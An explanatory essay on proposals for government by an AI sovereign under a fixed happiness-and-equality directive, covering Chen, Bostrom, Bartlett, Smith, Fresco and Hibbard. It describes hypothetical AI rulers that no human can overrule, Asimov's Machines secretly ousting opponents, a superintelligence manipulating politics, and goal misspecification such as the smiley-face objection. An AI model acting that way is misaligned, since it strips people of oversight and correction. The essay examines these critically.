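# Government by artificial intelligence under a fixed directive of equality and happiness

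## What it would mean for a machine to govern

Government by artificial intelligence under a fixed directive, or machine government, is a proposal to replace rulers, legislatures and courts with a computer system. The system would make the law, apply it to particular cases and enforce it, and no human official could overrule it. At the start, people would give it one permanent directive, to make people happy and to treat them equally, and everything it did afterwards would have to serve that directive.

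No state has adopted all of this, but *Machine Ruling* (2015), by Zhe Chen, proposes something close to it. Chen, a researcher at Northeastern University in China, describes a network of sensors, data centres and robots that would manage human affairs for "the long-term prosperity and happiness of human race". Sensors and phones collect information about people and things. Programs called strategy agents turn this information into policies, each in its own field, such as environmental protection, and action agents carry the policies out. Every person also has a resource agent, which plans their day, helps them with it, and tracks them to see that they comply. An "ethics/goals module" holds the basic aims. A checking program compares what the agents produce with those aims, and can correct an agent or shut it down. Humans build the first agents and fill the module. After that, the network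 creates, adjusts and destroys agents by itself.

### Doing a job and holding authority

Much of what Chen describes is clerical work, which governments already give to software. A program can sort benefit claims or draft a bill without governing anybody, because it lacks the authority to make the final decision. That authority belongs to whoever prevails when an official disagrees with the output. If a program wrote every line of a statute, parliament would still hold the authority because it could have voted the text down. Even a crude spreadsheet would hold authority over some small matter if the law made its result final. Authority doesn't depend on how clever the system is or what title it has. Albania made a piece of software called Diella a minister in 2025, but its authority still depends on who could reverse its decisions.

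The test gives a less clear answer when an official can overrule the program but never does. A caseworker with many files and a program that is usually right will mostly accept its recommendations. Her unused power still has some value because she or her successor can start using it again after a scandal, and machine government removes that power.

In a hypothetical case, a woman cleans offices for a few hours a week and receives a benefit for people on low incomes. The benefit office stops her payment because she earned too much in March. She replies that the March money was back pay for work she did in January.

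Her trouble begins with lawmaking, because somebody decided to count pay in the month it arrives. Today a legislature or a minister makes that decision, perhaps using a computer model of the costs, and she can write to her representative or vote for another one. Under machine government, the system writes the rule it predicts will serve the directive best, and it could rewrite that rule overnight. Its rule might well be better, since a system with records of ten thousand similar cases could have dealt with back pay properly from the start. But if it did not, and most citizens took her side, they would have no vote. The system would treat their anger as information about their happiness, not as an instruction it had to follow.

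In adjudication, software can already read a person's payslips and recommend a finding. A tribunal judge may reject the recommendation, sometimes for a reason no programmer thought of. If a machine governed without the judge, its recommendation would take effect as the ruling.

At the enforcement stage, a human government needs a clerk, her employer and possibly a bailiff to stop her money and recover what the office says she owes. Any of them can delay or refuse, out of decency or laziness, or because they know her family. A system that controls the payments needs none of them, which removes both favouritism and the chance that someone will refuse a cruel order.

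Appeals would change most. At present the cleaner can go to people outside the benefit office, to a court that may strike down the rule itself, and to a legislature that may repeal it. A machine government could also offer appeals, and they could be quick and good at catching errors. For example, a second program might find that the first had misread a payslip. Chen's checking program does something like this, but it belongs to the same network as the agents and tests decisions against the same ethics/goals module that they serve. The cleaner could win by showing that the decision served the directive badly, but not by arguing that the directive is wrong or that the money is hers whatever the effect on everyone else's happiness.

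### Tool, oracle, genie and sovereign

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) sorts advanced AI systems into four types, which help clarify what the proposal asks for. A tool is software that pursues no goal. An oracle only answers questions. A genie takes a high-level command, "carries it out, then pauses to await the next command". A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range objectives.

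In the benefit office, a tool would add up the cleaner's payslips. An oracle would tell the minister which income limit would lift the most families out of poverty. A genie would clear the backlog of claims when told to, then stop. A sovereign would already have decided whether there should be an income limit, or even a benefit.

Machine government requires a sovereign, because with a tool, an oracle or a genie, a person still has to act on the result or give the next order, and that person governs. A genie even makes its commander more powerful, which is the opposite of what people who distrust human rulers want. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, reports his related point that it is less obvious than it looks which types are safer, partly because some of them depend on a single human.

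The types overlap. According to the guide, Bostrom thinks the distinction between a genie and a sovereign is slight, and that any of the types could more or less imitate the others. An order such as "keep everybody content until further notice" would make a genie very like a sovereign. Bostrom also allows for a preview, in which the system describes what it is about to do. The preview only gives people advance notice unless a human can forbid the act, in which case the human makes the final decision and the machine no longer governs.

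A "sovereign" in Bostrom's sense is an AI that acts on its own initiative, and it need not rule anyone. In the guide, even an AI that works in an office counts as a sovereign if it acts independently. A machine that governs also has legal power over a population. Chen calls a machine "no more than a tool", but his network becomes a sovereign in Bostrom's sense when it takes over from its builders, and it has a whole species to manage.

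Thomas A. Smith's *Tools, Oracles, Genies and Sovereigns* (2015) applies the four types to the state. Smith is enthusiastic about AI in government because it could do the work with very low agency costs, the losses that arise when someone who acts for others serves himself instead. He expects people to be able to control tools, oracles and genies, but thinks a sovereign would be much harder to control, if anyone could control it at all. So one can accept most of the complaint against human officials and still refuse to make an AI sovereign, as machine government requires.

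### A directive is not a constitution

A directive and a constitution both stand above ordinary law, but they work differently. A constitution divides power among offices, sets procedures and lists rights, usually a good many of them. Smith describes the American founders' version as an attempt at clockwork, a framework that would keep government from tyranny even though the people inside it acted on ordinary human motives. A constitution gives no single quantity to maximise, so one parliament can lawfully set a generous benefit and another a mean one under the same constitution.

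A directive names the goal and leaves the rest open. If the system is to promote happiness and equality as far as possible, then one of those two benefits serves the goal better, and the other is a mistake that the system ought to correct. A directive also changes how rights work. If the constitution gives the cleaner a right to a hearing before anyone stops her money, she gets the hearing even if it wastes everybody's time. Under a directive, she gets it only while hearings do more for happiness and equality than the money spent on them would do elsewhere, unless the drafters wrote the right to a hearing into the directive itself. They could include that right and others, but each addition makes the directive more like a constitution and leaves more for someone to interpret.

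To follow such a directive, a machine needs a way to compare whole societies. Economists usually do this with a social welfare function, a formula that turns the condition of every member of a society into one score, which they can use to rank policies. The simplest adds up everybody's happiness; others give extra weight to the people who have least. The words "happiness and equality" do not specify which formula to use.

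A high score would also not establish a machine's legitimacy, its moral right to rule. A foreign army might run a country's hospitals better than the country's own ministers did, but that would not give it the right to be there.

Chen is unclear about whether the directive must stay fixed. His module "maintains and protects" its goals, but his definition of ruling includes "determining objectives" and "determining ethics", and he lists how to "realize and evolve" correct ones as an open problem. In the strict version of the proposal, neither the citizens nor the machine can alter the directive.

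### Where the idea comes from

The idea of deriving all law from happiness long predates computers. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham announced utility as the guiding principle of law in 1776, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* traces from there his lifelong work on a "pannomion", a complete body of law based on that principle. *Bentham's Constitutional Code and His Pannomion* (2022) lists its planned parts as constitutional, civil, penal and procedural codes. In Bentham's *Pannomial Fragments*, the one all-comprehensive end is the greatest happiness of the whole community, "governors and governed together". Security, subsistence, abundance and equality are lesser ends that serve as means to it. Equality is pursued only as far as the other three allow, so of the two goals in the modern directive, Bentham made equality the one that gives way.

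Voters, ministers and trained judges, not machines, would have run his system, and its rules still required their judgment. For instance, when several people compete for a benefit, he would give it to the person who would be most disappointed to lose it, and anyone who thinks another choice would produce more happiness would have to prove it. Portugal's government decided in 1822 to adopt his code but fell the next year.

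The machines come from Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In 2052 four great computers manage the economies of the world's four regions, and war and unemployment have disappeared. The World Co-ordinator notices small errors and suspects sabotage by an anti-machine society. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines must not let humanity come to harm, and humanity now depends on them, so they have quietly pushed their opponents out of influential posts. Human beings have apparently handed over only economic management, and they keep their offices. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, a short online reading of the story, points out that one of the regional Vice Co-ordinators nevertheless thinks of his job as mainly administrative. Authority has passed to the Machines without anyone deciding that it should. The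 story is not evidence about real machines, but it is an early and clear picture of a benevolent rule having consequences that its authors did not foresee.

The real projects that followed were more modest. In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a national network with a centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other cities and up to 20,000 terminals at important workplaces. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) treats OGAS and its rivals as plans for an automated information system to manage the national economy. Glushkov also hoped that electronic payments would help to abolish money. The computers would have gathered and processed planning data, but they would not have made law. The request for funds failed in October 1970, after a long fight in which the Ministry of Finance saw the project as a threat to its own position. *How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters, 2016)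 blames competition among self-interested institutions. The failure is a good example of agency cost, and it gives reason to doubt that officials would hand over their powers willingly.

Between 1971 and 1973, Salvador Allende's government in Chile worked with the British management theorist Stafford Beer on Cybersyn, a system that sent figures on output, supplies and absenteeism from nationalised factories by telex to a computer in Santiago. If a figure went out of range, the software alerted the factory, and if the factory did not fix the problem in time, the alert went up a level. People still discussed the problems and decided what to do. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, the telex network helped officials use about 200 trucks to keep the capital supplied. Engineers modelled only about twenty factories, however, and according to Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*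 (2011), the system was still unfinished when the military coup of September 1973 ended it. Beer also imagined an extension, Cyberfolk, through which citizens would signal in real time how satisfied they were with policies announced on television. Nobody built it, but it is probably the nearest any of these projects came to a government guided by a measure of public happiness.

The word "algocracy" came later, from research on office work. The sociologist A. Aneesh usually gets credit for it through his book *Virtual Migration* (2006), but he had already defined it as "the rule of algorithm" in a working paper, *Technologically Coded Authority* (2002). He had interviewed programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the United States and India, and noticed that software was taking over the supervisor's role. His example is a bank teller who cannot type an address in the space for a telephone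 number. Nobody orders her not to or punishes her for trying; the form won't accept it. Aneesh concludes that such authority needs no legitimacy in the older sociological sense, of people accepting a rule as valid, because it offers them no alternative to compare it with. The firms he studied gave machines control over the steps of a job, which is far short of the power to legislate. Later writers extended the word to any system in which algorithms limit the human role in public decisions, with government by machine as the extreme case.

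People who write about that far end disagree about how much to hand over to machines. Some, like Chen, think that humans govern badly and that machines would do it better. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has designed a machine to serve everyone's happiness, with most weight on the least happy. Some legal scholars expect lawmakers to state a goal and machines to turn it into particular commands. Others would let people choose the ends and machines only the means. Opponents of machine rule hold that it would be illegitimate however good its results. Much of the disagreement is about whether machines are more impartial than people, whether happiness and equality can be combined in one formula, and whether a machine would pursue that formula as its makers meant it. Another question is whether anyone should be able to change the formula once the machine is in charge.

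## The case that people govern badly and machines would govern better

Steven James Bartlett, a scholar of psychology and philosophy, makes the fullest attack on human rulers in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He starts from the claim that the human record of self-government is "dismal". He doesn't argue for this, because he thinks history has settled it. He also declines to define good government, because he thinks that people could debate the phrase forever and that any enlightened account of it will require government to be intelligent, reasonable, efficient and effective.

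Bartlett argues for a kind of ruler but gives it no directive. A clever and efficient state might put most of its effort into making people happy, or into making the country rich. A reader who accepts his whole essay would still need a separate argument for choosing happiness and equality as the goals.

### Limits of mind and temper

Bartlett's first group of human failings is cognitive. He says people have limited intelligence and memory, sort information badly, and make mistakes of fact and judgment. His main example is Miller's "7 ± 2", a rule of thumb from psychology that most people can repeat back only five to nine unrelated numbers or names. He thinks such a mind clearly cannot weigh the affairs of some 196 countries, each with its own economy, politics and religions. He also complains that the United States requires people to pass a test to drive a school bus, but not to become president.

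Presidents rely on departments, files, statisticians and computers because nobody can remember everything needed to run a country. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI system and a civil service with good software, and that gap is much smaller than the one between a computer and a person reciting digits. Some gap remains because somebody at the top still has to put the advice together, and a minister with twenty minutes for a briefing will miss things that a machine could take into account.

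The second group of failings is psychological. People have vested interests, let emotion rule them and think too well of their own species. They also suffer from what Bartlett calls "political obsession". They want to belong to a group, take their opinions from it, enjoy elections like sporting contests, and like to believe that their own view will affect the result. He thinks these dispositions also lead people to dehumanise outsiders and find meaning in war. A dispassionate machine would lack them, and a country it governed could give up campaign spending, insults between candidates and promises that the winner later ignores.

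Bartlett bases his claim that normal people are this destructive mainly on two of his own earlier books, and he admits that mainstream psychiatry does not recognise the "pathologies of normality" they describe. His account of politics is also rather selective. The cleaner who lost her benefit might vote to get the rule on back pay changed, without enjoying the contest. Elections also let people like her remove a government without fighting it, and a system of government by machine would need a substitute for that.

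### The driverless car

Bartlett uses the self-driving car as a small-scale example of government by AI. Drivers resist giving up the wheel out of habit and pride, but he expects them to do it because they will have fewer accidents. He argues that people have already handed stock trading, navigation and the control of advanced aircraft to machines largely because this "saves us from ourselves". He expects road rage to decline once angry people no longer drive, and government to improve in a similar way once they no longer govern.

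His best argument concerns learning. When a motorist joins a freeway without looking, hits a car coming the wrong way and dies, almost no other driver learns from it. A network of driverless cars could pass the lesson to every car at once and keep it, whereas people have to teach each new generation much of what the last one knew. Governments lose knowledge in the same way. One benefit office may work out how to treat back pay while the office in the next town gets it wrong for years because the only clerk who understood the problem has retired. A single system could correct every case overnight, but it could spread a bad correction just as quickly, and no other office would still be using the old method to reveal the mistake.

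The comparison is weakest on the choice of goals. A passenger chooses the car's destination, but citizens disagree about what their government should aim for. Everyone agrees that a collision is a failure, so engineers can count collisions and reduce them. When a government cuts a benefit, some citizens will see a failure and others a saving. A governing network would need a standard for judging results before it could select which lessons to pass on, and Bartlett set aside the question of what that standard should be at the start.

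Bartlett predicts false starts, mistakes and shortcomings that nobody can foresee, and recommends that governments bring in AI gradually. He also allows for a second path, which he calls complementary to the first. If people ever face their own limitations honestly, they may begin to correct them, and might then govern themselves well without depending so heavily on machines. The strict form of machine government would close off this second path, because no human official could overrule the system even after the population had become fit to govern itself.

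### A table of presidents

Bartlett's essay includes a table of intelligence scores for twelve American presidents, from 91 for George W. Bush to 182 for Bill Clinton. He credits it to the Lovenstein Institute of Scranton, Pennsylvania, which he describes as a think tank that has published such findings since 1973.

The institute does not exist. The Museum of Hoaxes' *The Lovenstein Institute IQ Report* traces the story to a website joke that began circulating by email in July 2001. The fact-checking site Snopes calls it a spoof, and the Scranton telephone company told History News Network that it had no listing for the institute. *The Guardian* printed the story as fact and later retracted it. Where real test results exist, they contradict the table. According to the Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics' *George W. Bush Low Intelligence Myth Debunked* (2001), John F. Kennedy scored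 119, though on a fairly crude test, compared with 174 in the hoax, and Richard Nixon scored 143, compared with 155.

Most of Bartlett's argument, including his points about memory, temper and shared learning, does not depend on the table. He calls the figures very approximate and says that even an IQ above 150 would mean little against problems of such complexity. Without the table, however, he loses his evidence that American voters have put people of below-average intelligence in the White House.

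The mistake is still awkward because Bartlett, in the same essay, quotes H. L. Mencken's remark that the average man believes an idea because it gives him pleasure, and the hoax flattered one American party at the expense of the other. A defender could reply that Bartlett's mistake is another example of human error, but a machine that learned from human writing would also find the hoax, in newspapers and in Bartlett's essay, and would need some way to tell it from a real study.

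### Officials who serve themselves

Thomas A. Smith's argument from agency costs requires only that officials serve themselves, not that they are stupid. For example, a minister may give a contract to a friend, or a clerk may leave difficult files until after her holiday. The public bears the losses and also pays for the auditors and inspectors who try to catch such conduct.

In *Tools, Oracles, Genies and Sovereigns*, Smith suggests that where the American constitution has failed, the mechanisms meant to compensate for human nature are at least partly to blame. The designers of an AI system could instead leave out the traits those mechanisms are meant to correct. A program that assesses construction bids, for example, has no friends in the business to favor and no career to advance. Much of Bartlett's case depends on a machine that understands the world better than people can, but Smith's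 does not, because he thinks even minimal AI could radically improve government.

Smith acknowledges that the people who design and install the system may be "exactly the humans who create agency costs in the first place", and that they may use it for their own benefit. He considers this unlikely and expects designers to keep agency costs low. The fate of OGAS gives some reason for doubt. The Soviet Ministry of Finance feared for its position, and officials with the same fear who cannot stop such a system have a motive to influence its design.

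Smith refuses to go as far as supporting an AI sovereign, partly because of concerns about control and partly because he thinks it would be a person. Humans could control an artificial person only by keeping it as a slave. If it also had conscious experience like ours, they would have to choose between being slave-masters and slaves. He therefore wants a firm line against research that aims to make machines conscious.

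It is doubtful that a sovereign machine would have to be a person, since a system might pursue a broad goal without any inner life, and Smith himself hopes that any such slaves would not be conscious. The objection about control does not depend on whether the machine is a person. A principal, the person for whom an agent acts, can say what she wanted and dismiss an agent who fails to provide it. If the public can no longer dismiss the machine or change its instructions, it has lost a principal's means of control, however unselfish the machine may be.

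### Fresco's computer without an ego

The industrial designer Jacque Fresco went further than Smith and imagined the result in detail in *Looking Forward* (1969), written with Kenneth Keyes. In the book's twenty-first century, a master computer called Corcen, short for Correlation Center, sits inside a mountain in the Rockies and coordinates people and machines throughout the world. Its rise began when politicians came to rely on "multi-scientists", people trained in several sciences, and on their computers. Voters then started to elect the scientists. By about the middle of the century, the computer had proved right every time it disagreed with the government's experts, and few of the experts had anything left to do.

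In the story, as in Asimov's tale of the Machines, authority passes without anyone deciding to transfer it. Nations also fade away, and the scientists in charge avoid marking the moment for fear of disturbing some of the older inhabitants.

The guide gives two reasons to prefer the computer. It can use far more information than any person, and "ego needs, emotional conditioning, or moodiness" do not affect its work. As a demonstration, Corcen predicts where fifty steel balls will come to rest when dropped onto a table, and all fifty stop on the marked spots. This is a fair test of prediction because everyone can see where the balls stop. A government computer might pass a similar test by forecasting how many families a new benefit would lift out of poverty, but no test of this kind would show whether the country should spend the money on those families or on a hospital.

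Keyes and Fresco insist that Corcen is a servant. It has an off switch on the wall, though people would also have to shut down a duplicate computer in Europe. But the guide warns that using the switches without careful planning would cause chaos, and one of the visitors reflects that nobody will ever touch them. Humans can formally overrule Corcen, so it falls just short of machine government, but they depend on it so completely that the difference is small.

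Corcen also helps make the citizens it serves. It engineers the cells from which babies grow, and each embryo receives an extra brain already imprinted with "basic attitudes". Children leave the nursery when their dealings with Corcen show that it is safe to let them out. The guide says that Corcen never tells people how to run their lives, but this is less reassuring because Corcen helped form what they want.

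Fresco later developed the idea in more practical terms through the Venus Project, an organisation that campaigns for what he called a resource-based economy, where goods are free to everyone and nobody uses money. In *Designing the Future*, Fresco (2007) wants sensors across the world to report on conditions such as water tables, crop disease and soil, and computers to act on the reports. He compares this to the way the body responds to an infected toe without waiting for a committee of cells. He expects people to play a smaller and smaller part in decisions, and most laws to become unnecessary as engineers remove the causes of the problems that laws address. Free goods would end theft, for example, and an automated transport system would do more for safety than a speed limit.

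Some of this is sensible. A safer junction prevents crashes that a road sign would not, and it treats a rich driver and a poor one alike. But Fresco's optimism depends on abundance. If there were plenty of everything, a machine would seldom have to choose between people, and its impartiality would hardly matter. Some things would stay scarce even in a very rich society, such as a house on a particular beach or an hour with the best surgeon. Somebody would also have to live beside the sewage works, and knowing the most efficient way to build it doesn't settle whose street should have it.

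Unlike Bartlett, Fresco asks what society should aim for, and he answers that it should be the well-being of all people and the protection of the environment. Once that aim is set, he says, the answers "become readily available". This is close to a directive, though happiness has only a small place in it. Asked whether people would be happier in its new society, the Venus Project replies, "Perhaps it isn't happiness that we seek", because each person defines happiness differently. It wants people to be free to choose their work and develop their abilities. It also expects to revise its designs constantly, which would be hard to reconcile with a fixed directive.

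Stephen Andriole, a professor of business technology, imagines a machine ruler called the Decider, which follows a single principle of equal, fair and consistent treatment. This principle includes the equality Bartlett leaves out, but not happiness. Its three requirements can also conflict. A rule that counts pay in the month it arrives treats every claimant consistently, but takes away the cleaner's benefit for work she did in January. To treat her fairly, the Decider would have to know which differences between claimants matter, and the principle does not list them.

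### From no self-interest to impartiality

*In 100 years, do we want our current politicians running the show*, a recent online essay, also favors a ruler without desires. Its model is Demerzel, the robot from the *Foundation* stories, who cannot own property and has no "self wants/desires". The essay proposes letting AI write and pass legislation on business taxes, illegal drugs and military spending, and handing over much of that responsibility today. It dismisses the fear that such a system might go wrong, since people have the same fear about driverless taxis and ride in them anyway. But a passenger can get out of a taxi and a city can ban the company, while citizens would have no similar way to escape or remove a machine that no official could overrule.

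This hope rests on the argument that officials favour themselves and their friends, whereas a machine has no self or friends to favour and so will be impartial. The conclusion does not follow, because self-interest is only one cause of partial decisions. A shop's scale has no interests, but a dishonest shopkeeper can still set it to read heavy. Even honest builders have to decide what the system should aim at, which records it should learn from and which answers count as good. Old records can also introduce favouritism that nobody intended.

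Even honest builders would disagree about how a machine should govern. Fresco wants food and other goods to be free for everyone. The Demerzel essay mocks government-owned grocery stores as "reinventing bread lines" and expresses concern that voters will bankrupt the country. Both advocates want a ruler with no interests of its own, but if each built one, the two machines would probably govern very differently.

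Fresco's supporters argue that his system would prevent corruption. *What are the safeguards against abuse of power in the society you envision?* (2009) argues that money is the basis of most corruption, so a society without money would remove the motive, and that computers would manage resources rather than people. Another text on the project, *What is the role of Cybernation as Decision Makers*, promises decisions that give no advantage to any nation or select group. But people also seek power for reasons other than money, and whoever controlled the free distribution of food and housing would have a great deal of it. A critical wiki article, *The Venus Project*, quotes the project's answer when asked who makes the decisions, which is "No one does." Fresco is more candid when he defends machines against the charge that they are dangerous, writing that humans "program machines and direct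 their use". He means that people deserve the blame for bombs and death camps. By the same reasoning, people would deserve the credit or blame for what a governing computer did.

Automation could still reduce agency costs a good deal. Supporters of machine rule can reasonably argue that one design is easier to inspect than a million private decisions. A human benefit system has thousands of clerks, any of whom can favour a relative. If software makes the decisions, the public has fewer people to watch and can test the program on invented claimants before anyone's income depends on it. Clerks would object to such a trial and might behave well only while it lasted.

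The temptation to interfere with that one design would be much greater, though, because bribing the person in charge of the program's settings could secure every decision, not just the one a bribed clerk can grant. Even *Building Political Superintelligence*, a political economist's blueprint for using AI in self-government, warns of a society run for "a tiny number of people who control the machinery that controls the world".

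Inspecting the system before it starts governing would not be enough, because its computers would still need repairs, new data, electricity and protection from attack. If engineers keep the power to change the program, they or their employers can change the government's decisions, and the public has a new set of officials to watch. Removing that power would stop engineers from favouring their friends, but it would also stop them from correcting a setting that had favoured certain people from the start.

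## A machine built to serve everyone's happiness, the least happy first

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) that machines far more intelligent than people should work for the long-term happiness of every human being, starting with the least happy. Bartlett gave his machine ruler no goal, and other advocates would have given theirs different ones. No other published design comes closer than Hibbard's to a directive of happiness and equality, and his is detailed enough to test on simple cases.

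### Machine values as the new social contract

Hibbard (2008) starts from the social contract, which he describes in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* as the laws, morals and conventions by which people live together. He thinks it has moved slowly towards equality, and points to the end of slavery in most places, the replacement of monarchies by democracies, and public education. He attributes this trend to people's evolved sense of social obligation and their roughly equal intelligence. Even the chess champion Garry Kasparov differs from other people mainly in skills that computers had matched by 2005, when they were still far from matching the skills he shares with everyone.

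Superintelligent machines would end this rough equality. A person can know about 200 others well, but Hibbard sees no limit to the number a machine could know. A machine that knew everybody could predict and manipulate a country's politics. He therefore expects machines to be the main power in society and their values to be "the primary means of defining the new social contract". He uses "values" to mean whatever the designers build the machine to increase. People can choose a machine's motives, though they have had to accept human nature as evolution made it, including its selfishness and fear of strangers.

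Hibbard's premise that intelligence is the ultimate source of power is somewhat hasty, since the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. But he is talking about influence, not legal office. A machine that could persuade ministers and most voters might get its way without any formal power, much as Asimov's Machines did.

### Happiness as each person expresses it

In Hibbard's account, a mind learns mainly by reinforcement. It acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever brought the reward. It also needs a simulation model, an internal picture of the world that it uses to trace rewards to the actions that caused them. Finally, it needs a discount rate, which sets how much a reward next year counts compared with one today. Designers give such a machine its values by choosing what counts as a reward.

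Hibbard would make human happiness the reward and let each person judge their own. He rejects a formula for well-being because he thinks self-expression shows more respect for human freedom. A formula based on income, health and friendships might rate a contented hermit as a failure, while Hibbard's rule would accept the hermit's own opinion. The disadvantage is that people who expect little may be satisfied with little. If the cleaner from the benefit office has never had a paid holiday, she may not think to complain about it.

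The machine would also have to account for more than momentary pleasure. Hibbard cites the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, which holds that people who chase pleasure don't find happiness, while people with a purpose outside themselves often do. Hibbard explains this in terms of learning: pleasure-seekers give too much weight to short-term rewards and have a poor model of what will satisfy them later. His machine would have an accurate model and a discount rate that strongly favoured life satisfaction over immediate enjoyment.

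This makes the design more paternalistic than the appeal to freedom suggests. Suppose the machine predicts that a young man will be glad at forty if it makes him finish his training now. He may object every day, but the machine counts his objections as short-term unhappiness, which the discount rate gives little weight. He is still the judge of his own happiness, but the machine gives the most weight to a judgment he has not made yet, which it has to guess.

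### Priority for the least happy

Hibbard draws on the American philosopher John Rawls for his idea of equality. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. He argues that they would first give everyone the most extensive basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for others. They would then allow economic and social inequalities only if these were attached to positions open to everyone and benefited the worst-off as much as possible.

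Maximin comes from the rule about the worst-off, and it ranks policies by how well the worst-off person does under each. Hibbard applies it to happiness, so his machines would try to raise the happiness of the least happy. He compares this to parents who give most attention to the child who needs it most. He also says it would prevent the tyranny of the majority. If nine people would enjoy oppressing a tenth person, adding up everyone's happiness might favour the oppression, but maximin would reject it because the tenth person would be worse off than anyone needed to be.

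Hibbard adopts Rawls's maximin rule but leaves out his separate protection of basic liberties, which Rawls puts before any question of who is worst off. If censorship made the least happy person slightly happier, the machine would have to censor. Maximin can also increase inequality, because it ranks outcomes by the lowest score. A policy that moved three people from 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 6 and 10 would count as an improvement, even though the gap between top and bottom would grow.

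Hibbard accepts that some inequality can be useful. He thinks twentieth-century communist states failed to produce enough wealth for happiness because people saw no link between their efforts and their results. But he expects machines to take over every job eventually. There would then be no need to motivate people to produce, so this argument for unequal incomes would no longer apply.

A better simulation model needs more computers, which take electricity and materials that people could use themselves. Hibbard would therefore let the machine expand its computing only when its model predicts a net increase in human happiness. This limit is sensible, but the machine would apply it to itself, using the same model that the new computers are meant to improve. The word "net" also suggests a total across everyone, which does not match the priority for the least happy. A new data centre that made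 a million people slightly happier and the unhappiest person slightly sadder would pass the test for computing resources but fail maximin.

### A design that leaves government in place

Hibbard wants democratic governments to regulate the values of intelligent machines, and he does not call for abolishing government. His list of dangers includes machines ruling the world, either for themselves or, as he thinks more likely, for a human elite. He thinks democracies deal with war, famine and poverty better than authoritarian governments do, and he wants a public movement, which he compares to the environmental and consumer safety movements, to press them to regulate. He also wants international treaties, and public money for research so that regulated projects can stay ahead of illegal ones. He points to disputes over wealth and euthanasia as evidence that machine values "must ultimately be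 settled by a political process".

Someone who wanted machine government could still use Hibbard's values as its directive. They would lose the protection he relies on, since voters could choose the values only once and could not correct them later. Even in his version, the voters' control might weaken over time. He says a superintelligent machine could manipulate politics, so a vote held after it was running would be harder to trust than one held before. He also worries that intelligence might increase so fast that the public would have no time to agree on a policy.

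He would extend the same values to people who move, or "upload", their minds into superior machine brains. He expects this to become possible one day, and he fears what people with ordinary human selfishness would do with that much intelligence. Society could therefore allow uploading only to people who accepted modified values that served everyone's long-term happiness. This would protect equality by requiring some citizens to change what they want, a condition that liberal democracies do not normally set.

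### The dead and the inconsolable

Hibbard noticed that a machine that gives priority to the least happy could have a reason to kill them. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 10, and three people score 4, 6 and 8. If the person at 4 dies and the machine stops counting her, the lowest score rises from 4 to 6, which is an improvement under maximin.

To fix this, Hibbard proposes continuing to count people after death, at the lowest possible score. Killing her would then change the scores to 0, 6 and 8, lowering the minimum from 4 to 0, so the machine would have a reason to keep her alive.

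People also die of other causes. If someone dies of a heart attack, their 0 stays on the list permanently, and no policy can raise the minimum again. Plain maximin would then rank every later policy equally, including one that killed someone else. In a sizable country, this would happen on the machine's first day.

Leximin mends this. It compares the worst-off people under two policies, and if they tie, it compares the next worst-off, and so on upwards. In the example it would pass over the dead woman's 0 and look at the survivors:

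| What happens to the two survivors | All three scores | Lowest score | Rank under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both become completely satisfied | 0, 10, 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing changes | 0, 6, 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Both become wretched | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| One of them dies | 0, 0, 8 | 0 | 4 |

The machine now has a reason to help the survivors and a reason not to kill them. But the last two rows are uncomfortable because they show that leximin would make both survivors wretched to prevent a single death. It would do the same to a million survivors, provided they stayed above 0. Such a machine might ban mountaineering, and probably most driving.

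Leximin leaves another problem unsolved. Suppose three living people score 1, 6 and 8, and the man at 1 has an illness that hardly anything relieves. One policy would raise him to 1.01 and let the other two fall to 2. Another would leave him at 1 and raise both of them to 10. Leximin selects the first policy because it compares the lowest scores first and considers the others only if those are tied. The problem arises because the machine can help him very slightly, at great loss to the other two. If he were completely beyond help, his score would be the same under every policy, and the choice would depend on the other two scores.

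No survey can measure a person's satisfaction to a hundredth of a point, so the machine might reorganise a country because of a measurement error. People would also learn that reporting misery got them more help. The cleaner might wait years for her back pay while the machine helped someone else only because he described his troubles more vividly.

Hibbard sees part of this problem. He writes that inconsolably unhappy people could distort the principle until machines "failed to serve other people at all", and that designers should avoid this. But in 2005 he offers no rule for avoiding it, only the hope that nobody will be inconsolable once a superintelligence is there to help. Better medicine might indeed relieve a lot of misery, but a machine that had to raise the lowest score by any means could also raise it by altering the person. A mother grieving for her child might not want drugs that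 stopped her from minding, and nothing in the 2005 design clearly forbids the machine from giving them to her.

### The smiling dolls

Critics raised a similar worry about the first version of Hibbard's idea, in a 2001 article. The article suggested that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently fix the result as the goal of more intelligent machines. In online discussions, critics objected that such a machine would make huge numbers of smiling dolls. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the objection its best-known form in a 2006 draft book chapter, when he asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in tiny molecular smiley faces.

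In the 2005 essay, Hibbard dismisses this as absurd, replying that the critics must think people are better at recognising human happiness than a superintelligence would be. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy would be too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, a mailing-list message to Hibbard, answers that "stupid" here only means far from what the programmers wanted. The code is the machine itself, not a set of instructions that the machine can reject if they seem foolish.

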